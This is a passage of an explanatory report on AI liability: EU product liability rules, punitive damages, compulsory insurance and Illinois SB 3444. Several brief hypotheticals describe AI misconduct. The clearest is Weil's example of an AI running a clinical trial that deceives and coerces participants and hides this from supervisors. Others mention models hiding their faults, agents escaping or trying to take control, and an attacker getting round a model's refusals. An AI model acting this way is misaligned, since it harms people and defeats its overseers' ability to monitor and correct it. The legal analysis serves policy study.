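*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's product liability rules from 1985. Because it is a directive, each member state must write it into its own law. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A model released earlier stays under the old rules unless an update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

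Many countries will probably miss the deadline of 9 December 2026 for writing the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that about a third had published draft bills. By September, Baird (2026) counted three countries that had passed their laws and twelve more that had drafts. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

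The directive makes clear that software is a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A company that substantially modifies the system outside the developer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. Victims must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between the two, but they do not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

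Several rules make this easier to prove. A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. This is a large change in much of continental Europe, where litigants have far less access to each other's documents than in the United States. The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
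- the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

If a product is defective and the harm is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The European Union gives the example of a victim who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

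The three European designs compare as follows.

| | Parliament's draft (2020) | AI Liability Directive (2022) | Product Liability Directive (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Operators | Whoever is at fault | Mainly manufacturers |
| What victims must prove besides harm and causation | Nothing more for high-risk AI | Fault | A defect, sometimes presumed |
| Do businesses have claims? | Yes | Yes, as national law allows | No |
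| Cap | €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other losses, per operation of a high-risk system | None | None, and countries may not add one |
| Compulsory insurance | For high-risk AI | No | No |
| Status, December 2026 | Never became law | Withdrawn | Adopted; covers products marketed after 8 December 2026 |

### A faulty update injures thousands

Suppose a European chemical plant uses an AI model to control its valves. In 2027 the developer releases a faulty update, the model opens a valve that should have stayed shut, and the escaping chlorine injures 5,000 people in the nearby town. Their losses average €200,000, or €1 billion in total.

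The directive works well for these residents. They could ask the court to presume that the model was defective, because it had obviously malfunctioned, and that the defect caused their lung injuries, because chlorine typically causes such injuries. The developer could not argue that the model was safe when it was first sold, since it supplied the update. It would owe the residents just as much if the plant's managers had also been careless. If a court found that version of the model defective, people injured at other plants that used it could rely on the finding.

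The new directive also helps the residents by forbidding caps on liability. The 1985 rules let each country limit a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, as long as the limit was at least €70 million. At that minimum, the 5,000 residents would have received an average of €14,000 each. Under the €2 million cap in the Parliament's 2020 draft, the average would have been €400. But without compulsory insurance, the residents could still collect only what the developer and any other liable companies were able to pay.

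The developer's best defence would be to show that even the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the model was under its control. What its own staff knew is irrelevant, so the developer could not avoid liability by skipping a test that would have revealed the defect. But if no such test existed, the residents could lose even though the model was defective. Member states may remove this defence for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it, so a country could remove it for frontier AI.

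The directive compensates only people, so businesses would get nothing. The plant could not claim for its ruined equipment, and a shopkeeper could not claim for a week's lost trade. Property used only for work is excluded, but a plumber could claim for a van that he also drove at weekends. The rule for data is stricter, and the plumber could not claim for the loss of files he used for both work and private purposes.

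Purely economic loss does not trigger liability either. If a defective model stopped payments for a week and cost businesses €5 billion, the directive would give them no claim. They would have to rely on contracts or national fault law, which compensates economic loss more readily in some countries, such as France, than in others. The withdrawn proposal would have made fault claims easier to prove, so its absence matters most for disasters of this kind.

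### A criminal misuses the model

If the widow's husband had died in Europe, the directive would mean that, unlike in the United States, she would not have to argue that software is a product and the attacker's guilt would not reduce what the developer owed her. The developer would owe her for all the losses her country's law recognised, which it would not in California, though European courts usually award much less for grief.

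She would still have to prove the model was defective. The developer would point out that the directive does not treat information as a product. In a 2021 case under the old rules, the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product just because it had printed harmful health advice. The widow would reply, as she would in an American court, that her claim was about the model's safeguards, not the information it gave.

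The developer could also argue that the public judges a product's safety by its foreseeable uses, which the European Union describes in one passage as resulting from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Planning a mass murder is not lawful, even if it is predictable, and a kitchen knife is not defective because someone commits murder with it. Under the directive, however, a company remains fully liable when a third party exploits a security weakness in a defective product. Getting round a model's refusals looks more like exploiting such a weakness than using a knife. A court would have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect a model to withstand six weeks of attempts.

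A breach of the AI Act might give the widow a stronger argument. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. If a court treated this duty as a mandatory product safety rule and found that the developer had broken it, the court would presume a defect. No court has yet decided whether the duty counts as such a rule.

The two unread flags would help her less under the directive than in a negligence case, because they show a failure by the company's staff. The directive does not cover services on their own, but it treats a digital service as part of a product if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions. She could argue that monitoring was such a service, or sue for negligence under national law.

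Causation would also remain difficult to prove. European courts often require a high degree of probability, so a rule that requires only a likely causal link helps victims there. But the new standard may be little easier to meet than the American one, which already requires victims to prove only that their account is more likely true than not. If there was only a 40% probability that the model made the difference, as in the earlier example, a court might not find the link likely.

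If the attacker had downloaded a free open-source model that its developer supplied outside any commercial activity, the directive would not apply to that developer. A company that built the model into a commercial product would be liable for the model's defects. The exemption is meant to protect researchers and volunteers, but it is less clear how it applies to a large company that gives away a model to attract customers for its other services. The directive describes open-source software as free for anyone to use, modify and share, so a model with a restrictive licence might not qualify.

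### Why proof of a defect makes liability lighter

Under the directive, a developer owes nothing if its model was as safe as the public was entitled to expect, however much harm the model caused. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, so victims of those activities do not have to show that a product was defective.

The directive would therefore allow a careful release that should not happen, like the one in the earlier example, as long as the precaution made the model as safe as the public was entitled to expect. Strict liability for a dangerous activity would stop that release if the developer expected to pay for all the harm.

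Courts could narrow this difference by expecting more safety from dangerous products. The directive already says the public is entitled to particularly high safety from products such as life-sustaining medical devices. If judges took the same view of models that could help cause a catastrophe, many failures would count as defects. But a developer could not know in advance how much safety a court would demand.

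The directive also excludes products that the manufacturer has neither put on the market nor brought into commercial use. A research model that escaped during testing and damaged a chemical plant would probably fall outside it, although this case best fits strict liability for dangerous activities.

Member states can still go further by imposing liability on grounds other than a product defect. Unless it says otherwise, the directive bars them from making its rules on defective products stricter. But a country could make frontier developers strictly liable on the ground that their activity is dangerous. If several countries did so in different ways, developers would face the patchwork of national rules that the Commission tried to prevent in 2022.

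## What if the loss is larger than anyone can pay?

The EU's new directive forbids caps on damages, but victims still cannot collect more than the developer and its insurers have. When a company could cause far more harm than it can pay for, some victims go without compensation and the company has less reason to prevent the harm. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wants courts to treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks when smaller accidents reveal them, and requiring developers to carry insurance. As of December 2026, no American legislature has enacted either proposal for frontier developers.

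### A penalty no larger than the company

Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how limited assets distort decisions about risk. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 the same as one with a liability of $30,000, because he loses everything either way. He therefore does risky things too often and takes too little care when he does them.

The same logic applies to the release that earns $7 million and carries a yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 billion in harm. A $4 million precaution would halve that chance. If the developer is worth $2 billion and strictly liable, its expected liability is $2 million without the precaution and $1 million with it. The precaution costs more than it saves the developer, so the developer skips it, releases the model and expects to keep $5 million, while society expects a net loss of $3 million.

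A richer developer would choose differently, and how rich it must be depends on the liability rule.

| Developer's assets | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $4 billion | Releases without the precaution | Releases without the precaution |
| $4 billion to $7 billion | Releases with the precaution | Releases without the precaution |
| More than $7 billion | Releases with the precaution | Does not release |

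In the middle row, strict liability gives a worse result than negligence, as it did when the developer expected to pay for only 60% of any harm. The economic case for strict liability therefore depends on developers being able to pay for most of the harm they might cause.

### Which developers could pay $10 billion?

Anthropic could pay for a very large loss. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026, and $147.4 billion in total assets, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with more cash, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*.

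However, a developer's other creditors would also have a claim on that money. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, put Anthropic's contracts for computing power and other infrastructure at up to $807 billion, though it can cancel some of them. If a developer went bankrupt, lenders with security would generally be paid first, and suppliers would then share what was left with the victims.

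Stock market value is an even less reliable measure of what victims could collect. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was worth $1.77 trillion when it went public in June 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. A catastrophe caused by one of its models would probably wipe out much of that value before any court awarded damages. The prospect of losing that value should still make shareholders cautious, which can deter the company from taking risks even if victims never receive the money.

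Smaller developers have less to lose. A start-up with $50 million would count the risk in the example as a cost of $50,000 a year, so it would have no financial reason to spend $4 million to reduce it. A frontier developer can also be small at first. Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was $41 million, and its cash and short-term investments were still only $20.3 billion at the end of 2025. So a liability law that works well for today's largest companies might fail for the next company to build a dangerous model.

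### Charging for a disaster that has not happened

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, notes that a court cannot collect damages for the largest catastrophes, because the developer would be bankrupt and the courts themselves might have stopped working. He proposes that courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident if the same system could easily have caused a catastrophe. The developer would then have to pay while it still had money for the risk it took.

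Suppose a model has flaws that create a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is $100 million, but a developer with $50 billion would count it as only $500,000, because it could never lose more than it has. Suppose the same flaws also create a 1% chance of a $100 million incident, which the developer could pay for. To make the developer expect to pay $100 million for the catastrophic risk, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages to each of these smaller incidents ($100 million divided by 0.01).

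In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss would be $2 billion. Weil would divide that amount among the participants as punitive damages, giving each $20 million.

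This example leaves out the chance that the smaller accident would happen at all. If that chance was only 1%, the developer expected to pay just $20 million in punitive damages when it put the system to use, not $2 billion. Weil's general formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, can correct for this:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

*S* is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and *N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. In the $10 trillion example, *N* and *CP* are each $100 million, and *CT* is $1 million, which is 1% of $100 million. If the last fraction is 1, the award is $10 billion.

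However, Weil also suggests estimating *CT* from the harm the system has actually done. That would set *CT* at $100 million and cut the award to the same amount. A developer deciding whether to release the model would then expect to pay only $1 million for a risk with an expected harm of $100 million. A statute based on the formula should therefore base *CT* on the harm that a developer ought to have expected at release.

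The last fraction makes the size of the award depend on the kind of accident. *EP* measures how far preventing the plaintiff's injury would also prevent a catastrophe. If precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, *EP* is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average of this measure across all compensable harms. An accident in which a model deceived its supervisors would therefore usually lead to a larger award than one in which it misread a decimal point.

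### Disasters without a smaller accident first

Some disasters may give no warning. A model that could cause a catastrophe might also be able to hide its faults, and a criminal who used a model to design a pathogen would try to keep it secret until he released it. Weil accepts that if a developer is confident no smaller accident will come first, the threat of punitive damages will not affect its decisions.

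In his interview with Filan, Weil replies that smaller accidents need not happen, as long as developers think one is likely to come before a catastrophe. He expects some systems to reveal their faults early, perhaps because they pursue only one narrow task or because they try to take control and fail. The Hugging Face breach makes this more plausible for AI agents that escape, since OpenAI's agents exposed a serious weakness while doing limited damage. The breach is less reassuring about criminals who use a model in secret.

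A developer might also prevent the small incidents without reducing the catastrophic risk, for example by training a model to avoid the particular kinds of deception that had led to lawsuits. Weil's formula is meant to keep this from lowering the developer's expected punitive payment. If the developer cut the chance of a $100 million incident from 1% to 0.1%, the punitive award for each incident would rise from $10 billion to $100 billion, and the expected payment would stay at $100 million.

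But this works only if the developer can pay $100 billion. A developer with $50 billion could lose no more than that, so its expected payment would be at most $50 million. If it prevented every small incident, it would face no lawsuit and pay nothing. Weil told Filan he worries about this possibility.

The judgment-proof problem thus limits Weil's remedy as well. At the original 1% chance of an incident, a developer worth $2 billion would expect to pay no more than $20 million, although the expected loss from the catastrophic risk alone is $100 million. That would still be a large improvement on ordinary compensatory damages, under which the developer would expect to pay about $1 million.

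### What if experts disagree about the risk?

In the example, one expert might put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10 million. The first estimate would lead to punitive damages of $1 trillion and the second to $100 million. The jury would have to choose a figure in that range.

Weil suggests that researchers use tests of the model to narrow the range. For each possible route to a catastrophe, they would estimate the chance that the model could follow it and the chance that it would if it could. If those chances were 10% and 1 in 10,000, the risk from that route would be 1 in 100,000. Adding up the risks from the known routes would give a minimum estimate, since nobody can list every route. The experts would have to judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it at release, without being swayed by the accident that followed.

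Weil also argues that every policy on AI risk depends on such estimates, even if nobody states them. A jury would have the advantage of seeing how the system failed, unlike a regulator writing rules in advance. This is a good argument against demanding certainty only from juries. But a regulator can often act on a rougher estimate. It might require a $4 million filter whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, whereas that difference would change a punitive award a hundredfold.

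Weil adds that juries can make large errors as long as they do not lean in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect. Bankruptcy weakens this argument, because overestimates would not make up for underestimates if the developer could not pay the larger awards in full. If half of all juries would award $1 billion and the other half $19 billion, the average award would be $10 billion, but a developer with $5 billion would pay an average of only $3 billion.

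A fixed formula would make awards easier to predict. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed one in which punitive damages rise with the number of warning signs on a checklist. Weil told Filan that he finds this formula arbitrary, partly because many of the signs are matters of degree. He would welcome a statute with a better formula, based on figures that juries could easily estimate.

### A ratio of 100 to 1

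Current law usually allows punitive damages only for serious misconduct, but the developer in the example might have been merely negligent or, under strict liability, might have taken every reasonable precaution. Weil wants courts to drop the misconduct requirement. In his view, punitive damages are mainly meant to deter conduct that compensatory damages would not deter enough, and this extra deterrence can be necessary even when the developer acted without malice.

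Even if a state did this, the Constitution would limit the amount of punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, Utah's highest court had approved $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer whose handling of a claim had caused a couple $1 million of harm. The US Supreme Court rejected that ratio of 145 to 1, and its guidelines would rarely allow even 10 to 1.

In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), which arose from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the Court cut punitive damages from $2.5 billion to $507.5 million, the same amount as the compensatory damages. It was applying maritime law, so the decision does not set a ratio for state courts. But the Court suggested that the Constitution might well have required the same limit in that case.

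The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is 100 to 1 in the $10 trillion example and 200 to 1 in Weil's clinical trial. If courts allowed a ratio of only 1 to 1, the developer would owe at most $100 million in punitive damages for the $100 million incident. Since the incident has a 1% chance of happening, the developer would expect to pay $1 million for a catastrophic risk with an expected harm of $100 million. A ratio of 9 to 1 would raise that to only $9 million.

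Weil replies that some precedents support high ratios. The best is probably *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. The participants in the clinical trial would have been only a tiny fraction of the victims of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

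Weil thinks a statute could give developers the fair notice that the Constitution requires before a court imposes a heavy penalty. But the rule in *Philip Morris* would still apply, so the Supreme Court would probably have to distinguish or change its precedents. Weil does not expect judges to adopt his proposal without a statute. He told Filan that judges had not followed a similar recommendation by the economists Polinsky and Shavell, who wanted punitive damages to make up for wrongdoers who escape liability.

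*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) also proposes paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. This would reduce the windfall for people who lost $100,000 and won $20 million, but if the fund took too much, victims and their lawyers would have less reason to prove the catastrophic risk. A government could avoid lawsuits by taxing each model's risk at release. Weil prefers liability because a model's danger is hard to measure before it has failed.

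### Making developers buy insurance

Insurance can make a company with few assets pay for more of the risk it creates. The $2 billion developer would not buy enough voluntarily. A fair premium for $10 billion of cover would be $10 million a year without the precaution, but the developer expects to pay only $2 million a year if it stays uninsured. The other $8 million would cover losses beyond its assets, which it would never have to pay. Weil therefore wants the law to require insurance.

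If the insurer can check whether the developer has taken the precaution, it can charge $5 million with the precaution and $10 million without it. The $4 million precaution then saves the developer $5 million in premiums. But the release would still lose money, because the precaution and premium together cost $9 million and the release earns $7 million. The developer therefore holds the model back, as a strictly liable company with more than $7 billion would.

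The result is worse if the insurer cannot check whether the developer has taken the precaution. Suppose the release earned $12 million, enough to make it worthwhile even with the precaution. A fully insured developer would gain nothing by spending $4 million on safety, because its premium would be the same either way. The insurer would expect this and charge $10 million. The developer would then release the model without the precaution and keep $2 million, and the chance of disaster would be twice what it would have been with the precaution.

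Insurers can check some precautions more easily than others. Shavell notes that an insurer can verify a safety device at low cost, but may not know how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. An insurer could confirm that an AI developer checks its users' identities, but would find it much harder to know whether staff heed warnings like the two flags that nobody read in the widow's case.

Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could release the model only if it could afford a policy covering that harm or had enough capital of its own. Insurers could then restrain founders who do not believe in the danger. Regulators would also have to make sure insurers could pay. An insurer with $5 billion that sold a $10 billion policy would be judgment-proof too, and might charge too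 little for the same reason that developers take too little care.

Weil told Filan that insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion. He would use punitive damages only for risks above the insurable amount, and would raise the threshold if a developer showed that it could buy more cover. But a small developer might have no insurance for punitive damages. California does not let insurers pay them, and PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes a new standard clause, proposed for use from January 2026, that excludes punitive damages from business liability policies. If the law allowed and required cover for punitive damages, the fair premium for the 1% chance of a $10 billion award would be $100 million, equal to the value of the catastrophic risk.

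### Why insurers struggle to price AI disasters

Insurers can price car insurance using millions of past accidents, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to work from. A fair annual premium to cover a $10 billion disaster is $10 million if the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, but $100 million if it is 1 in 100. Because such disasters would be rare at either rate, an insurer might not find out for decades that its estimate was wrong.

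Losses that happen together are a separate problem. Suppose one insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use the same model, each with $10 million of cover and a 1% yearly chance of a full claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million. If a single flaw affects every business at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. Average claims are the same, but the insurer needs nearly $9.9 billion in reserve on top of a year's premiums. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the reserve adds almost $500 million to the yearly cost, about five times the expected claims.

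Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that insurers' fears of systemic, correlated losses had risen to the top of the industry's risk models. A developer could reduce this risk by releasing a model or an update gradually, so that a flaw would harm a few customers before it reached the rest.

### What insurers exclude and what they sell

In 2025, the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* also reports, citing the Financial Times, that AIG told Illinois regulators to expect more claims over generative AI. An insurer that is allowed to use an exclusion may still leave it out of some policies.

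In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover for injury and damage linked to a business's products or finished work. The third removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. Its text, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies to any such injury "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that American courts often read broadly.

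The broadest version could leave victims without compensation even after a fairly small accident. If a clinic's chatbot recommended a dangerous dose and the clinic's general liability policy contained this exclusion, injured patients might have to rely on the clinic's own assets or another policy. Berkley went further in policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and managers of benefit plans, with an "absolute" exclusion for the use or development of AI.

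As of July 2026, the industry did not know how many insurers had adopted the ISO exclusions. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal, expected insurers to adopt them quickly, but thought some would cover AI for an extra premium because customers might reject policies with broad exclusions. Older policies that do not mention AI may still cover it. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, argued that they let insurers keep covering businesses they might otherwise refuse altogether.

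Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* mentions products from Munich Re and from Armilla, a start-up working with Lloyd's. The law firm Fenwick finds that AI exclusions are more common than such cover, and compares the market to the early market for cyberattack insurance. Insurers first covered cyberattacks by accident under general policies, then excluded them, and finally sold separate policies.

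AI insurance may develop in the same way for ordinary losses. The number of AI lawsuits rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal, so insurers will soon have more data. But most of those cases concern matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so they will not help an insurer estimate the chance that a model disables a power grid.

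Developers' own insurance is still small compared with the possible losses. In October 2025, OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, or 3% of the $10 billion loss in the example. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, again citing the Financial Times, says OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its roughly $60 billion in investor funds to pay claims.

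Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, and perhaps for the whole industry, to cover. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the warning. Companies have legal reasons to disclose every serious risk to investors, so the warning doesn't measure how much cover insurers could provide. But it suggests that a law requiring $10 billion of cover today might stop releases by every developer that could not set aside the money itself.

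### Caps, pools, public money and minimum capital

If developers cannot buy enough insurance, a legislature could limit what they owe, spread the loss across the industry, use public money, or require developers to hold more capital. These measures have very different effects on safety.

Capping liability gives a rich developer the same incentives as a poor one. If the cap were $2 billion, a company with $130 billion would skip the $4 million precaution for the same reason as the company worth $2 billion. Nuclear law combines a cap with compulsory insurance and strict regulation. Weil rejects this approach for AI because, he argues, nobody yet knows which rules would make a highly capable AI system safe, whereas regulators do know how to make a nuclear plant safe. He therefore wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the worst losses.

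An industry pool would have more money for victims than one small developer, but splitting losses equally weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. If ten developers split a $10 billion loss equally, the one that caused it would pay only $1 billion. Skipping the precaution would add $500,000 to its expected costs and $4.5 million to those of the other nine combined. The nine would therefore have good reason to insist on the precaution if the law let them inspect their rival or expel it from the pool. Basing each developer's contribution on its risk would also strengthen its incentive to be careful.

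Unlike a private insurer, a government does not need to hold billions of dollars in reserve, because it can borrow after a disaster and repay the debt over decades. But if taxpayers cover every loss above $2 billion for free, the developer has no more reason to be careful than it would without the cover. A fair fee for that cover would be $8 million a year if the developer did not take the precaution and $4 million if it did. Charging this fee would restore the incentive, though officials would have to judge the developer's safety as accurately as an insurer would.

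Minimum capital rules would require a developer to have a certain amount of money before releasing a dangerous model. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe care, because the company's own money remains at stake. However, the rules also exclude companies that could pay for precautions and insurance but not for the whole disaster. A start-up that would earn $15 million from the release could afford the $4 million precaution and a $5 million premium, but it could not raise $10 billion. Shavell therefore concludes that the best minimum is lower than the possible harm.

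A high minimum could leave frontier AI to a few very large companies. Regulators would also have to ensure that a developer that meets the requirement on the day of release doesn't then pay the money out to shareholders or pledge it to lenders.

The table shows how much the precaution would save the developer in expected liability, premiums and fees. Unless otherwise noted, the developer is strictly liable and worth $2 billion. The precaution would be worth its cost only if it saved more than $4 million.

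| Measure | Who pays for a $10 billion disaster | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No special measure | Developer pays $2 billion; victims bear the rest | $1 million |
| $2 billion cap on a rich developer | Developer pays $2 billion; victims bear the rest | $1 million |
| Full insurance, premium based on safety | Insurer | $5 million |
| Full insurance, same premium for all | Insurer | Nothing |
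| Equal pool of ten developers that can all pay | All ten developers | $0.5 million |
| Free government cover above $2 billion | Developer, then taxpayers | $1 million |
| Government cover with a risk-based fee | Developer, then the government | $5 million |
| Minimum capital of $10 billion | Developer | $5 million |

Another option is to make parent companies, lenders or investors liable as well. Shavell explains that this can lead them to insist that the company take more care, if they can see what it is doing. The ARCH Act's rule on affiliates goes partway towards this. Extending liability to every investor would be riskier, because many would know little about a model's safety and might stop funding start-ups.

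None of these measures could cover the $10 trillion loss, which is more than the US government spends in a year. Weil's punitive damages would at least make developers pay something for that risk before such a loss, if a smaller accident came first and the courts allowed the award. Safety regulation and criminal penalties do not depend on a company's wealth. An official can block a release by a developer with no money, and an executive can go to prison after his company is bankrupt. But as Shavell points out, regulation can reduce the danger only if the regulator knows which precautions to require.

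## Should following safety rules protect an AI developer from liability?

Safety rules can restrain even a company that has no money to pay damages. Some developers and legislators would let these rules replace part of liability law, so that a developer that met stated safety conditions would owe victims less, or nothing. Such a safe harbour can reward precautions, but only if the conditions require something useful and somebody checks that developers meet them. Illinois SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported but that has not become law, would have protected developers from almost all liability for some of the worst disasters if they published two documents.

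### Which disasters would SB 3444 cover?

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, applies to "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, "caused or materially enabled by a frontier model". The harm must also happen because either somebody creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

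Whether the widow's case meets that second condition depends on the weapon. If the attacker killed his 200 victims with a chemical weapon, their deaths would be critical harms and the developer could use the shield. If he used ordinary explosives, their deaths would not qualify, because explosives are not on the list and a man directed the attack. The widow could then sue for negligence as she can now.

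The shield is also limited to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or with computing power that cost more than $100 million. If a smaller model helped with the same chemical attack, its developer would have no protection.

### The hundredth victim

Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for critical harms if it met the publication conditions and did not cause the harms "intentionally or recklessly". The bill doesn't define recklessness, although the term's meaning varies from state to state.

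Suppose the attack was chemical, and the widow's lawyers put her chance of proving recklessness at 10%, compared with 60% for ordinary carelessness. With their other estimates unchanged, her chance of winning would fall from 10.5% to 1.75%. If nobody else was seriously injured, the developer's expected liability would be about $104 million if the attack killed 99 people, as it is today, but $17.5 million if it killed 100.

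Liability under SB 3444 becomes lighter as the harm grows, which is the opposite of how a strict tier works. Under the ARCH Act, the hundredth death would raise the developer's expected liability to $250 million.

Congress has also limited liability for very large losses, but it has usually provided another source of compensation. Nuclear operators contribute to a shared layer of insurance, and a tax on vaccines funds compensation for vaccine injuries. SB 3444 neither creates a fund nor requires insurance. Since the attacker in the example died with almost no money, the families would probably receive nothing.

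### Two documents that nobody has to approve

The first document is a safety and security protocol. It must summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, which results would cause concern, what the developer does to reduce the risks, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also describe whether and how the developer uses outside assessors. A developer could apparently satisfy the last requirement by stating that it uses none.

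The second document is a transparency report, which the developer publishes when it releases the model. It summarises the test results and the steps taken to deal with any risks. The developer may remove trade secrets and other sensitive information from both documents. It can also skip them if it doesn't reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

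No agency would review the documents, and the bill sets no minimum standard of safety. It also gives developers a reason to promise little, because a developer must have followed its own protocol "prior to the release of the frontier model" to keep the shield. A cautious developer that promised ten tests and ran nine could lose the shield, while one that promised only two and ran both would keep it.

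The words "prior to the release" create another gap. If the developer runs the model itself, its protocol must explain how it will monitor for critical harm. But under the bill's wording, the developer does not lose the shield merely by neglecting that monitoring after release. The developer in the widow's case would keep the shield despite the two unread flags, unless they proved recklessness.

A developer with a similar protocol could qualify in two other ways. It could agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. Or it could sign an agreement that gives a US federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation and lets the government publish information about its evaluations of released models. OpenAI had already signed the EU code in 2025 and a testing agreement with a federal institute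 in 2024, so it might have qualified without doing much new.

Neither route requires good results. A developer could keep its liability shield even if its model did badly in every federal evaluation, although releasing that model might be reckless. The European route is also odd, because signing the code gives a developer no immunity under Europe's own product liability rules.

### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' reply

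OpenAI had already sought something like these alternative routes. In August 2025, its chief global affairs officer asked California's governor, in a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), to have the state accept such frameworks as compliance with its own law.

Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reports two main reasons OpenAI gave for supporting SB 3444. A spokesperson said the approach focused on reducing the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, objected to a "patchwork" of inconsistent state requirements and called for a federal framework.

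The second reason supports uniform safety rules better than it supports a shield against damages. A developer that publishes one protocol for the whole country still faces fifty states' liability laws, and a shield in Illinois alone would make those laws less alike. The first reason would be stronger if the bill required developers to reduce risk rather than describe how they do it.

Munis (2026) collected critics' views of SB 3444 in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that fault typically doesn't matter when companies engage in highly dangerous activities, and that it would be very hard to prove that a developer intended harm. No court has yet classified AI development as such an activity, but SB 3444 would hold developers to a lower standard than even ordinary negligence. Weil called the publication duties "a very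 weak requirement" in return for near-total protection. Anthropic also opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations described it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, another Illinois bill. It would require public safety and child protection plans and make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

### What happened to the bill

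Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, and it went to a subcommittee on AI and social media. The Senate extended the committee deadline three times. On 22 May it sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, according to the legislative history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), which records no vote on the bill. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

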